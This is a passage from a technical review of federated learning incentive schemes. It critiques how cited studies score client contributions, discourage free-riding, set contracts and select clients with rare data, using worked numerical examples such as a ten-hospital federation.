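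Pejo suggests that a single round might be enough to score clients in the stable cases. The census result only weakly supports this. The model had already learned the task well in the first round, which the scores exclude, so clients had little left to contribute afterwards and their scores could not vary much.

Pejo also concludes that scores are more stable with more clients, but part of this effect comes from the scores being smaller. Twenty clients share roughly the same improvement as four, so each score should be about a fifth as large, and its variance would fall to a twenty-fifth even if the scores were no more stable relative to their size. For non-IID images, the variance fell only to about a sixth, so the fluctuations roughly doubled relative to the size of the scores. For non-IID film reviews, the variance hardly fell at all. Recognising rare contributions matters most in a federation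 of many clients with different data, and such a federation cannot safely rely on scores from one round.

### Averaging many runs

Geimer and colleagues followed the volatility study with a remedy called FedRandom. They treat a client's scores under different aggregation rules as noisy measurements of one underlying contribution, which they estimate by averaging. In every round, the server picks one of five rules at random: FedAvg, FedAvg with momentum, FedAdagrad, FedAdam or FedYogi. Ten rounds allow almost ten million different sequences, so the server can collect as many measurements as its resources allow, whereas averaging over the eight rules of the first study would give only eight.

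In 324 scenarios, they compared the average of 30 FedRandom runs with the average over the eight fixed rules. They used the same datasets, client numbers and divisions by size as the first study. FedRandom's scores varied less between runs in 94 per cent of the scenarios, usually by a wide margin. Its average was closer to the size-based yardstick in 85 per cent, and the error for the worst-off client was smaller in 82 per cent.

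Accuracy improved less than these percentages suggest. Geimer and colleagues write that FedRandom cut the distance to the yardstick by more than a third in half of all scenarios. But they also report average distances for 36 settings, each covering nine scenarios. The reduction exceeds a third in only three of those settings, and the median reduction is about 11 per cent.

Some of the gain may come from leaving out Krum, the least accurate rule in the first study. Krum is among the eight fixed rules but not among FedRandom's five. If seven rules gave a client 30 per cent of the reward and Krum gave it 50, Krum alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.6 points and raise the average by 2.5 points. Comparing FedRandom with the average of the same five rules would show how much the random mixing itself achieves.

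The second study also lacks the first study's equal-pay benchmark. For three clients, the formula implies that equal pay would on average be no more than 0.41 from the yardstick in very uneven divisions, 0.15 in slightly uneven ones and 0.05 in nearly even ones (plain distances, the square roots of the earlier figures). On CIFAR-10, FedRandom's distances were about 0.21, 0.25 and 0.34, so it was much better than equal pay in the first case and worse in the other two. The 0.34 is surprisingly large. It corresponds to an error of about 27 percentage points for the worst-off client, compared with about 6 for FedAvg in the first study. The first study's tuned halting round may explain part of the difference.

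Each measurement requires a complete federation in which every client trains and sends updates again, so 30 measurements take 30 times as much computation and communication as one. Three hospitals that need a day to train a model would need a month to work out what each should be paid. FedRandom also does not produce a better model than the established rules, so a federation that prefers another rule for its real model would run all 30 only for the scores. Geimer and colleagues argue that the extra work is acceptable in federations of a few well-equipped organisations, where payments are most likely and a dispute over one could break up the project.

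More runs bring the scores closer to a fair payment only if their average is right. The experiments test this using dataset size as the measure of fairness and clients with similar categories, so they cannot show how FedRandom scores a client with rare data. If M's contribution is consistently negative when the updates are recombined, more runs will only make its negative score more precise.

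## How clients respond when pay does not track quality

A client that understands how the server pays can change its behaviour to suit. A hospital that expects the same reward for 500 records as for 10,000 may send 500, and one that expects the server to mistake its rare cases for noise may not join at all. A simple model of this choice gives client $i$ a payoff of

$$u_i = a_i + R_i - c_i m_i$$

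where $a_i$ is the accuracy of the model it receives, $R_i$ is any payment on top, $m_i$ is the number of examples it contributes and $c_i$ is the cost of each example, all in the same units as accuracy.

### When contributing nothing is the best reply

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, leave out payments and assume that every example is as good as any other. Accuracy then depends only on the total number of examples, $m$. In their worked case it is

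$$a(m) = \max\bigl(0,\; a_{\text{opt}} - 2\sqrt{k/m}\bigr)$$

where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best attainable accuracy and $k$ is the difficulty of the task. A client working alone collects data until one more example costs more than the accuracy it adds, which happens at $m^* = k^{1/3} c^{-2/3}$.

Suppose $a_{\text{opt}}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 2.5 and each record costs one hospital 0.00005, measured in units of accuracy. On its own, the hospital would collect 1,000 records and reach 85 per cent accuracy, at a total cost of 5 percentage points. Nine other hospitals have costs twice as high and would each collect 630 records on their own. If all ten share one model, the nine benefit from the first hospital's 1,000 records for free. Another record would cost them twice as much as the accuracy it adds, so they contribute none.

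Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in their model, the federation always ends up with exactly the data that its lowest-cost member would have collected alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding. If the task is too expensive for any client to take on alone, nobody contributes. Otherwise, only the client with the lowest costs keeps collecting, and it may not have the best data.

Procaccia and colleagues study clients with different data who each want a model that works on their own cases. Suppose 98 per cent of Alice's cases are type A and 2 per cent are type B, Bob's are the reverse, and each needs a model trained on both types. One record from each gives a 96 per cent chance of covering both types. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to draw 149 records to be 95 per cent sure of getting a type B case. Once she does, Bob has no reason to contribute, and Alice has to keep supplying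 the records because he doesn't.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no client gains by changing its own choice alone. The two-record outcome is also an equilibrium here, so Alice and Bob might reach that better outcome by luck. In other cases that Procaccia and colleagues construct, even the best equilibrium costs more than cooperation would, by a factor that grows without limit as clients demand lower error. Some of these games have no equilibrium unless clients choose at random.

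### Adverse selection

Suppose half of the clients have good data, worth 10 to the server, and need at least 7 to cover their costs. The other half have weak data, worth 2, and costs of 1. A server that cannot tell them apart can pay each client at most 6, the average value. The good clients leave because 6 does not cover their costs, an outcome economists call adverse selection. The average value then falls to 2, so the server can pay the remaining clients at most 2. The federation loses the 3 in value, net of costs, that each good client would have created.

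A score does not have to be perfect to prevent it. Let the score identify each client correctly with probability $q$. A server that breaks even can pay $2 + 8q$ for a high score and $10 - 8q$ for a low one, the average values of the clients in each group. A good client then expects to earn

$$q(2+8q) + (1-q)(10-8q) = 10 - 16\,q(1-q)$$

This reaches 7 when $q$ is 0.75, so a score that is right 75 per cent of the time is just accurate enough to keep the good clients, provided that they all join. At 70 per cent they would expect 6.64, and all of them would leave.

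The server could use a less accurate score if it paid more unequally. If it paid 12 for a high score and nothing for a low one, it would still break even, and good clients would stay as long as the score was right at least 58 per cent of the time. But if the score was right 60 per cent of the time, good clients would earn nothing in two rounds out of five. A small hospital may be unable to wait for its earnings to average out.

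These figures assume random errors. If the score is permanently right about 70 per cent of the clients and permanently wrong about the rest, a good client with a high score earns 7.6 every time and stays, while one with a low score is offered 4.4 and leaves. Random errors at the same rate would drive out every good client, so permanent errors do less damage overall, but they always affect the same clients. Clients with rare data are likely to be among them if the score measures agreement with the majority.

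### Moral hazard

A client can also stay in the federation and do less work. Economists call this moral hazard, and it arises when the server cannot observe effort directly. Suppose training costs a client $C$, faking an update costs nothing, and the server pays $B$ to every client that it does not flag. It flags free-riders with probability $d$ and honest clients with probability $f$. Training earns $(1-f)B - C$ and faking earns $(1-d)B$, so training is the better choice only if

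$$(d-f)\,B > C$$

A one-point rise in the percentage of false positives weakens the incentive to train exactly as much as a one-point rise in the percentage of free-riders who go undetected. The table uses a reward of 10 and a training cost of 7.

| Honest clients flagged | Free-riders flagged | Payoff from training | Payoff from faking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.0 | 1.0 | Train |
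| 25% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Fake |
| 35% | 100% | −0.5 | 0 | Leave |

False positives can push honest clients to free-ride or leave. An honest client that the server often flags will do better by faking updates if the server misses some free-riders, and by leaving if it catches them all.

A low average false-positive rate can hide this, because the errors may fall mostly on one client, as they could with Nakamura's detector. Raising the reward would not help a client that the server always flags, because for that client $f$ is 1.

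### Contracts by quality type

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, try to solve both problems with a menu of contracts, each specifying a registration fee, an accuracy benchmark and a reward. A client picks a contract, pays the fee, trains its model and submits it to the server for testing. If the model meets the benchmark, the client gets the reward; otherwise, it loses the fee. The R3T scheme, which pays more for early rounds, also uses a menu.

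A client's type, $\theta$, measures how much of the space of possible examples its data covers. If it makes effort $e$, between 0 and 1, it passes with probability $\theta e$, and its payoff from a contract with reward $R$ and fee $f$ is

$$U = \theta e R - f - \tfrac{c}{2}e^2$$

A client's best effort is $\theta R / c$, so better data and higher rewards both lead to more effort. The server sets each fee so that a client gains nothing by choosing the contract for the type below its own.

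Suppose $c$ is 6, weak clients have $\theta = 0.5$ and good ones have $\theta = 0.8$. The lower contract has a reward of 4 and a fee of 0.33, and the higher one has a reward of 6 and a fee of 1.40. The last two rows show what happens to a good client if the server's test fails it too often.

| Client | Payoff, lower contract | Payoff, higher contract |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | −0.65 |
| Good | 0.52 | 0.52 |
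| Good, passes three quarters as often as it should | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Good, passes half as often as it should | −0.12 | −0.92 |

With an accurate test, the weak client signs the lower contract. The good client is indifferent between the two contracts and is assumed to sign the higher one, making an effort of 0.8. If the good client passes the test only three quarters as often as it should, it signs the lower contract and halves its effort. In the server's records it would then look like a weak client, with nothing to indicate that the test was at fault. If the good client passes only half as often as it should, it leaves.

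Tian and colleagues assume that the server knows the cost of effort and how common each type is, and they prove that no client loses by signing the contract meant for it. The server could earn more than it would by following their advice to set each reward equal to the full value of a passing model. With equal numbers of weak and good clients in the example above, cutting the lower reward from 4 to about 1.6 and adjusting the fees would raise the server's average profit from 0.87 to 1.02, because the lower contract would tempt good clients less. They also assume that, for a given effort, a client is as likely to pass a hard benchmark as an easy one.

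Tian and colleagues found that a model with 93 per cent accuracy on a client's own data scored 46 per cent on the server's. They attribute the gap to the difference in coverage between the two datasets, and therefore set low benchmarks for handwritten digits, from 23 to 41 per cent. A client with examples of only one digit could still score no more than about 10 per cent on a balanced test, so it would fail even the lowest benchmark and lose its fee. Tian and colleagues report higher accuracy than two other schemes, but only for a single round of training, so clients had no chance to react to an unfair result.

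### Better models for larger contributions

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping as a remedy for catastrophic free-riding. The server rewards clients with a better model instead of money. A client that contributes no more than $m^*$, the number of examples it would have collected for itself, gets a model no better than its own data would produce. For each additional example, the server improves the model by slightly more than is needed to offset the client's cost of collecting it, until the client receives the full shared model.

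If ten hospitals all have the lower cost from the earlier example, each now contributes about 2,600 records, instead of the ten contributing 1,000 in total. The model's accuracy rises to 93 per cent. But each hospital spends the equivalent of 13 percentage points on data, so its payoff is 80, the same as if it had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds in general: all the gains from working together go into the model's accuracy, which benefits its eventual users. They also prove that no scheme can collect more data without leaving some client worse off than if it had trained alone. The proof assumes that the server knows each client's costs and that the examples are interchangeable.

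Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, extend accuracy shaping to clients with different data and add a payment. In their mechanism, RealFM, clients tell the server how many examples they use, what each one costs them and how they value accuracy. After training, the server pays for every example beyond the number the client would have collected alone, at the rate

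$$r = (1-p)\,\frac{\phi_C(a_C)}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $\phi_C(a_C)$ is the value of the finished model to the server and $p$ is the share of it that the server keeps. The rate is the same for everyone, so a record of a rare disease earns as much as a mislabelled record of a common one.

Bornstein and colleagues prove that RealFM has a unique equilibrium, in which every client contributes at least as much data as it would have collected alone and none is worse off for joining. This result depends on the shared model being at least as accurate as any client's own. They acknowledge that this condition may fail for a client whose data differs greatly from the majority's. The small hospital in the ten-hospital federation could easily be such a client, because it has almost no influence on the shared model.

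In simulations with 16 clients, contributions were up to four orders of magnitude higher than under an adapted version of the earlier mechanism. The *RealFM* abstract on Amazon Science gives a much smaller improvement, of up to seven times. The result depends heavily on how the simulated clients are assumed to value accuracy, as well as on the mechanism. Bornstein and colleagues suggest valuing accuracy $a$ at $1/(1-a)^2 - 1$, which makes a rise from 98 to 99 per cent worth 7,500 and a rise from 48 to 49 per cent worth 0.15. Clients with these preferences will collect far more data than the baseline's clients, which value every percentage point equally.

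### Paying clients to resemble a reference

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, object to schemes that measure contributions by the number of examples. In their scheme, effort means collecting data that brings a client's mix of categories closer to a published reference mix. They measure the remaining distance by

$$\delta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl|p^{(k)}_i - p^{(c)}_i\bigr|$$

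where $p^{(k)}_i$ is category $i$'s share of client $k$'s data and $p^{(c)}_i$ is its share of the reference. The server compares each client with a randomly chosen peer, $k'$, and pays an increasing function of

$$\frac{Q}{\Phi\delta_k^2 + \Phi\delta_{k'}^2 + \Upsilon}$$

The server sets $Q$, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ are constants from a bound on how much the two clients' models can differ in performance.

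Suppose the reference mix is 15 per cent rare disease and 85 per cent common cases. A large hospital with only common cases has a distance of 0.15, while the small hospital with only rare ones has a distance of 0.85. If $\Phi$ is 300 and $\Upsilon$ is 200, both at the low end of Pang and colleagues' estimates, and the peer is a large hospital, the small hospital's fraction is about half a large hospital's. To earn more, the small hospital would have to collect common cases, which the federation already has plenty of.

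*Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) proposes mechanisms to encourage data representative of the whole population. A federation can reach that goal without each client's data being representative. For example, nine ordinary hospitals and one specialist hospital together have more representative data than ten ordinary hospitals.

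The server cannot observe $\delta_k$ directly, so it would have to infer it from the models it receives. If it paid a client more for a smaller performance gap with its peer, two free-riders that both returned the model unchanged would have a gap of zero and earn the maximum. The small hospital would have a large gap whenever the server paired it with a large hospital.

Pang and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium if clients' payoffs are "well-behaved". Their definition requires that a client's payoff never fall when its own effort rises. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because full effort is then always a best reply. It also excludes cases where the burden of extra effort outweighs the reward. In their simulations, the payoffs of four randomly chosen clients stayed stable during training, and a client that deviated from its calculated best effort earned less on average.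 The researchers computed these payoffs from their own formula, so the simulations check the calculation more than they test how a real client would behave.

### Building participation into aggregation

Two methods from 2026 treat clients' decisions as part of training. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, propose IncentFedAvg, in which clients adjust how much data they use after every round:

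$$N_{i,r+1} = \Pi_i\bigl[N_{i,r} - \gamma\,(\text{marginal cost} - \text{marginal benefit})\bigr]$$

Here $N_{i,r}$ is the number of examples client $i$ uses in round $r$, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\Pi_i$ keeps the number between the client's minimum and maximum. The client reports the new number, and the server uses it to weight the client's model. Maleki and colleagues prove that if clients' interests satisfy a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, contributions approach that equilibrium quickly while the model continues to train.

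The equilibrium may still exclude clients. In one simulation with five clients, the three that could supply up to 15,000, 18,000 and 13,000 examples ended up contributing that many, while the two with limits of 8,000 and 6,000 contributed none. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to costs that exceeded benefits. The method also minimised a quantity that grows with total participation. They describe this quantity as rewarding participation, but minimising it may have helped to push the two clients out.

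IncentFedAvg measures a client's contribution by dataset size, and Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model the quality of individual examples. Scoring errors cannot affect its convergence guarantee, but only because it does not use scores. If two clients had the same costs and benefits, one with 15,000 mislabelled images would reach the same equilibrium as one with 15,000 good ones, and the server would give their models equal weight.

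In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) assume that clients join a round only if the shared model works well enough for them. In their method, FedUCA, the server sends each client the weight its model had in the average. The client removes its model from the average, adds it back at different weights, and measures the accuracy of each blend on its own held-out data. It then sends the server a curve summarising the results, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server looks for weights that minimise how far clients fall below these minimums.

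Suppose a client's accuracy is $0.5 + 1.2r(1-r)$ when its weight is $r$, and it leaves if its accuracy is below 0.70. In a federation of ten with equal weights, its accuracy would be 0.61, so it would leave. FedUCA could keep it by raising its weight to 0.21. But the weights have to add up to 1, so if all ten clients were like this, the server could satisfy only four of them.

On three image datasets, between 51 and 54 per cent of clients took part under FedUCA. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fewer than 12 per cent took part under FedAvg and two other baselines. FedUCA's accuracy on one division of CIFAR-10 was 66.9 per cent, against 16.6 for FedAvg. Much of that gap came from the first few rounds, when the shared model was too poor to attract clients. When the researchers forced every client to take part for the first five rounds, FedAvg reached 47.7 per cent. On one division of CIFAR-100, the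 same change brought FedAvg within 1.2 percentage points of FedUCA.

Yashwanth and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to mixing several sets of weights at random, which they argue can satisfy clients when no single set would. This contradicts their assumption that each client's curve bends downwards, which makes a client at least as well off with the average of the sets as it is, on average, with the sets themselves. That average is itself a single set, and it satisfies every client that the mixture does. Using five sets instead of one did raise participation on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 53 per cent, perhaps because the server then aimed at a pessimistic estimate of each client's accuracy and so left a margin for error.

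FedUCA could help the small hospital, whose negligible weight under FedAvg gives it little reason to stay. Because FedUCA works without a contribution score, it cannot misclassify the hospital as a free-rider, but it also cannot identify a real one. The server gives more weight to dissatisfied clients and relies on their own reports of how dissatisfied they are. Yashwanth and colleagues assume these reports are truthful and leave out computing costs.

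### Guarantees when measurements are wrong

Accuracy shaping tolerates almost no error, because it collects the most data by rewarding each example with barely more than it costs. Suppose the server credits one of the ten equal-cost hospitals with only nine of every ten records it contributes. The hospital would have to supply 2,900 records to be credited with the required 2,600, lowering its payoff from 80 to about 78.5. It would do better to collect 1,000 records and work alone.

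The server could offer a larger margin. If it rewarded each extra record with 20 per cent more than its cost, the undercounted hospital would just about gain from staying. But each hospital would then reach the full model with about 2,300 records, so the federation would collect roughly a tenth less data. The margin also has to be large enough for the client that the server misjudges most, and the server may not be able to identify that client.

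Kong, Li and Zhou (2022) make this dependence on measurement explicit in *Incentivizing Federated Learning*. Their server ranks clients' models by accuracy on a validation set and sends each client the average of its own model and those ranked below it. The best client therefore benefits from everyone's data, while the worst gets back only its own model. They prove that clients contribute at least as much as in ordinary federated learning, but the proof assumes that the server can measure performance precisely and that more data always makes a better model. In the ten-hospital example, the small hospital would come last and receive nothing from the others, however many rare cases it added. The nine large hospitals would be almost tied, so chance would decide how many other models, from one to nine, were averaged with each hospital's own.

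Basing rewards on the Shapley value does not remove the problem. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, design payments between clients that add up to zero and prove that, at equilibrium, each client's payoff equals its Shapley share. A server that estimated those shares by recombining updates could get the sign wrong, as it did for client M in the three-client example. Payments based on the estimate would give M a reason to leave a federation that needs it.

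Paying clients only at the end of training would let random errors in their scores average out, but *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* warns that clients who have to wait that long may leave, and proposes rewarding them with different models as training proceeds. Early rewards are based on fewer measurements, so a client that is unlucky in the first few rounds may leave before its score stabilizes.

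Procaccia and colleagues avoid scores by repaying each client the cost of the examples it supplies. They prove that clients then gain nothing by misreporting what kind of data they have. In the adverse-selection example, the good clients would receive 7 and the weak ones 1, so nobody would have to leave, and the server would spend an average of 4 on data worth 6. But the server has to know each client's costs. If it relied on the clients' own figures, a weak client could claim a cost of 7, and the server would again have to find out whose data was good.

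## Are high-quality clients under-represented?

Unfair rewards may drive high-quality clients out of a federation, but those that stay can also be under-represented. They may get too small a share of the reward, have too little weight in the model, or take part in too few rounds. A client can be under-represented in one of these respects but not in another.

Suppose a server draws 5 of 50 clients at random in each round and weights their updates by dataset size, as FedAvg does. One client is a Maverick with five times as much data as each of the others, or 9.3 per cent of the total. The server draws it in a tenth of the rounds. It carries 56 per cent of the weight in those rounds and none in the rest, so its average weight over the run is 5.6 per cent. Although every client is equally likely to be selected, the Maverick has only about 60 per cent of the influence that its share of the data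 would justify.

Each kind of under-representation needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Smaller share of the reward | Payments below what the client is due by a yardstick chosen in advance |
| Less weight in the model | Low aggregation weights, with poor accuracy on cases that only this client can teach |
| Fewer rounds | Counts of how often the server selects each client and receives its update in time |
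| Departure | Membership records from real federations, with the reasons for leaving |

The answer also depends on how quality is measured. In the ten-hospital example, the small hospital ranked last by dataset size and first by Shapley value, so a low payment to it would be evidence of under-representation if quality is measured by Shapley value, but not if it is measured by dataset size.

### Reward and weight

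Evidence on rewards comes from simulations. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Krum and the trimmed mean tended to rank Heroes below other honest clients. In a five-client experiment by Yang and colleagues, a Maverick earned less than the other clients even though it had every class they had, plus one more. In a federation of 50 clients, Yang and colleagues found that their own method, FedMS, gave Mavericks higher rewards than six alternatives did. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they gave difficult classes extra weight when calculating the FedMS rewards but not the others, which could raise Mavericks' rewards even if their contributions were the same.

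A free-rider can also rank much higher when a Maverick is present. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* tested whether cosine scores would rank a free-rider below the other clients. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.96 in a federation without a Maverick and 0.08 in one with a Maverick, where the free-rider usually outscored nearly all the other clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.79. The free-rider held a few common classes, which may raise a score based on agreement.

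In the same study, when the server weighted clients by Xu and colleagues' cosine score, the model's accuracy on the rare classes was zero on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in all three runs. With equal weights, it was 82 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 40 per cent on CIFAR-10. But the cosine weights also did badly in federations that were not designed around Mavericks. On skin-lesion images divided by their natural sources, accuracy averaged over the classes was 26 per cent, against 61 per cent with equal weights. Some of the failure on rare classes may therefore come from a wider problem with the scheme or with how the researchers implemented it.

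ShapFed, a score based on agreement that compares clients' updates class by class in the model's final layer, did less damage. It reached 82 and 38 per cent on the rare classes, about the same as equal weights.

### Selecting rare-data clients

Random selection gives every client the same chance of being chosen. *VARS-FL* (2026) objects that a client with rare but important data, however useful, has only a 10 per cent chance of taking part in each round when ten clients are drawn from a federation of 100. Such a client is under-represented only if its usefulness entitles it to more than an equal share of the rounds.

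Huang and colleagues tested whether Shapley scores would give Mavericks that larger share. In their 2021 experiments, each client's chance of being selected depended on its share of the Shapley scores. One Maverick held every picture of trousers in Fashion-MNIST. Training converged slowly, and Shapley-based selection had no clear advantage over random selection. The researchers attribute this to the Maverick's low early scores, which would make the server select it rarely at the start. This is plausible, but they do not report how often the server selected it.

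Results from Yang and colleagues suggest the same. With two Mavericks among 50 clients, two Shapley-based selection methods reached 74.0 and 73.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 73.8 per cent for random selection. On CIFAR-10, the two methods reached 61.5 and 59.9 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for random selection.

Selecting the Maverick in every round doesn't solve the problem either, because a client can be over-represented even if no other client has its data. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the model at first learned about as well as one trained on evenly mixed data, but later did worse than with random selection. The Maverick had more data than the other four selected clients combined, so every average leaned towards trousers.

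Their selection method, FedEMD, therefore favours Mavericks early and avoids them later. Clients report their mix of classes once, before training. In round $t$, the server draws client $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\, d_i^{\text{global}} - t\,\beta\, d_i^{\text{current}}\bigr)$$

where $d_i^{\text{global}}$ is the distance between the client's mix and that of the whole federation, and $d_i^{\text{current}}$ is the distance between its mix and that of the data the server has selected so far. On Fashion-MNIST, $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\beta$ was 0.0015. If a client's two distances are equal, they cancel out in round 100. Before then, unusual data raises its chance of selection, and afterwards it lowers it.

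The table shows how many rounds each method needed under FedAvg to reach 99 per cent of random selection's best accuracy. The figures are averages of three runs, and the rival is the method that came closest to FedEMD over the four datasets.

| Dataset | Random selection | Closest rival overall | FedEMD | Rounds saved against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 72.3 | 51.0 | 40.0 | 22% |
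| Fashion-MNIST | 110.7 | 92.0 | 79.7 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143.0 | 143.7 | 107.0 | 26% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 179.7 | 179.0 | 95.0 | 47% |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of at least 26.9 per cent. That figure is the average of the last column, so "at least" applies across rival methods, not across datasets. On CIFAR-10 a different method needed only 119.7 rounds, which cuts FedEMD's lead to 11 per cent. Under FedSGD, a simpler aggregation rule, FedEMD needed 140.0 rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 140.7 for random selection.

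These results show that the timing of a Maverick's participation matters. Huang and colleagues report speed and overall accuracy but give no selection counts for FedEMD, so it is unclear whether the Maverick took part more often over a whole run or only earlier. The method also relies on honest reports, so a free-rider that falsely claimed to hold a rare class would improve its chance of selection in the early rounds.

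FedMS uses class-by-class Shapley scores instead of reported data. The server draws clients with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $S_i$ is client $i$'s accumulated score, with more weight on classes that the model finds difficult. It then tries out combinations of the updates it has received and averages only the group with the highest total accuracy across classes. The server can therefore select a client, receive its update and still give it no weight.

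In the 50-client experiment, FedMS reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, while six other methods, including FedEMD, reached between 73.5 and 74.5. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy on the Mavericks' two digits, but a model that never recognised either digit could score at most 82 per cent overall, whichever two they were. The FedMS model must therefore have learned something about them. Random selection and FedEMD did about as well with the Mavericks as without them, which suggests that their models learned little or nothing about those digits. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, with 64.8 per cent for FedMS and between 59.9 and 62.7 for the others.

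It is less clear that FedMS selected the Mavericks much more often, because Yang and colleagues do not publish selection counts either. The formula turns small differences in score into small differences in probability. If a Maverick scored 0.2 and everyone else scored zero, the server would draw it in about 12 per cent of rounds instead of 10 per cent. Even with a score of 1, it would be drawn in only about a quarter of rounds. Much of the gain may come from the second step, in which the server discards updates that dilute the Maverick's. The 2024 experiments do not separate the effects of the two steps. The 2025 journal version adds tests with adversaries and free-riders, and Yang and colleagues report that FedMS still improves the model and recognises valuable clients better.

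### Selecting by loss or dissimilarity

In *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026) counted how often the server chose each client. They trained on handwritten digits with 20 clients, selecting three in each of 350 rounds, and measured inequality in these counts with the Gini coefficient.

One of their methods, Power-of-Choice, draws ten candidates, favouring those with larger datasets, and picks the three with the highest loss. After two opening rounds that included every client, it almost completely excluded some of them. One of these clients had only four of the ten digits and another had only five. Their loss was lower because they had fewer digits to tell apart, and the method treats low loss as a sign that a client has little left to contribute. Halleryd and colleagues do not say whether those digits were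 scarce elsewhere. The result is good evidence that loss-based selection can exclude clients with narrow data, but not that it excludes valuable ones.

The same rule had a different effect on a harder task with 50 classes of photographs, where the three clients with the smallest datasets were among those selected most often because their loss was high. *VARS-FL* argues that high loss is a poor guide to a client's value, since it may only mean that the client's data differs from the rest. Wrong labels also raise a client's loss.

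Another method picks the most unusual clients, those whose models process data least like the global model does. It had the most unequal participation on the digits, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.59 against 0.47 for Power-of-Choice. Its accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 91.8 for Power-of-Choice and 95.0 for training with all clients in every round. Halleryd and colleagues conclude that more diverse participation makes better models. However, they left out random selection because its results vary from run to run, so the experiment cannot show whether either method is better than choosing clients at random. Random selection would have had a Gini coefficient of about 0.07 by the last round.

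Masud, Jahin and Hasan (2025), in *HeteRo-Select*, also favour dissimilar updates but prevent the server from choosing the same clients repeatedly. Their score is

$$S_k = V_k + 0.3\,D_k + 0.2\,F_k + 0.2\,A_k$$

where $V_k$ is the client's loss on a scale from 0 to 1 and $D_k$ is one minus the cosine similarity between its last update and the running average. $F_k$ is higher for clients that the server has selected less often than average, and $A_k$ grows with the time since a client last took part. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the start of training, the client with the highest score is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the one with the lowest, and by the end it is 7.4 times as likely.

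With 100 CIFAR-10 clients and ten drawn in each of 100 rounds, every client took part between 5 and 16 times. Random selection would typically give a range of about 3 to 18. The method reached 70 per cent accuracy in 56 per cent of the time reported for FedCG, a leading method that chooses clients and compresses their updates, and it sent 18 per cent less data. In a single run without the dissimilarity term, final accuracy fell from 73.0 to 71.1 per cent. Without the terms for selection counts and waiting time, it fell to 71.8 per cent.

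The method made these gains when clients differed moderately. When the data was more severely skewed, accuracy peaked at 68.2 per cent, and in the most extreme setting it peaked at 59.2 per cent, so the method missed its target in the conditions where clients with rare data matter most. Masud and colleagues do not report accuracy for individual classes.

They also did not test the method with dishonest or careless clients, which its score might favour. A client that sends random numbers would score close to the maximum for dissimilarity, and a client with wrong labels would get a bonus for its high loss. The score also determines each update's weight and how much of it the client can transmit, so such a client could have more influence as well as take part in more rounds.

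### Removing clients with bad labels

Contribution scores can also work as intended. Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, simulated five clients with handwritten digits and randomly corrupted 30 per cent of one client's labels. On average over 100 repetitions, the server removed this client very early, while the others generally stayed longer.

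In their scheme, clients collect new data before each round, at a cost of 0.0002 per example. A client makes a loss if this cost exceeds the improvement in the model's accuracy on the client's validation data. With about 100 new examples per round, accuracy has to improve by two percentage points for the client to break even. The server may remove only clients that make a loss. Before doing so, it weighs the loss against the client's leave-one-out score, and a leniency setting determines how much that score counts.

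The leave-one-out score identified the corrupted client because all five clients had the same kind of data and about the same amount of it. Wrong labels make a model worse at recognizing digits in general, so their effect is visible on any reasonable validation set. Removing a clean client takes useful examples away from the model, while removing the corrupted one does little harm and may help.

The value of rare data is harder to detect because it improves the model on only a small share of cases. If a rare class makes up 1 per cent of the validation set, a client that raises accuracy on it by 50 percentage points adds only half a point to overall accuracy, which random variation between runs can hide. A low total score alone cannot distinguish a client with wrong labels from one with rare cases. Scores can miss even label noise, as GTG-Shapley did in Pejo and colleagues' experiments.

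Travadi and colleagues' scheme could also remove a good client. In another simulation, one client supplied five times as much data as each of the others, of equal quality, and the server removed it first on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. All five clients gained about the same accuracy from the shared model, but the large one paid five times as much for its data, so it was the first to make a loss. When one client instead supplied half as much data as the others, it stayed longest.

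The scheme is supposed to prevent this with payments between clients, which make each client's final payoff proportional to its contribution. But the server decides which clients are making a loss before it counts these payments, so it can remove a major contributor whose loss the others would have covered. In Travadi and colleagues' worked example, two of three clients make equal losses, and one of those two accounts for half of the total contribution. If the leniency setting is below about 0.04, the server removes both.

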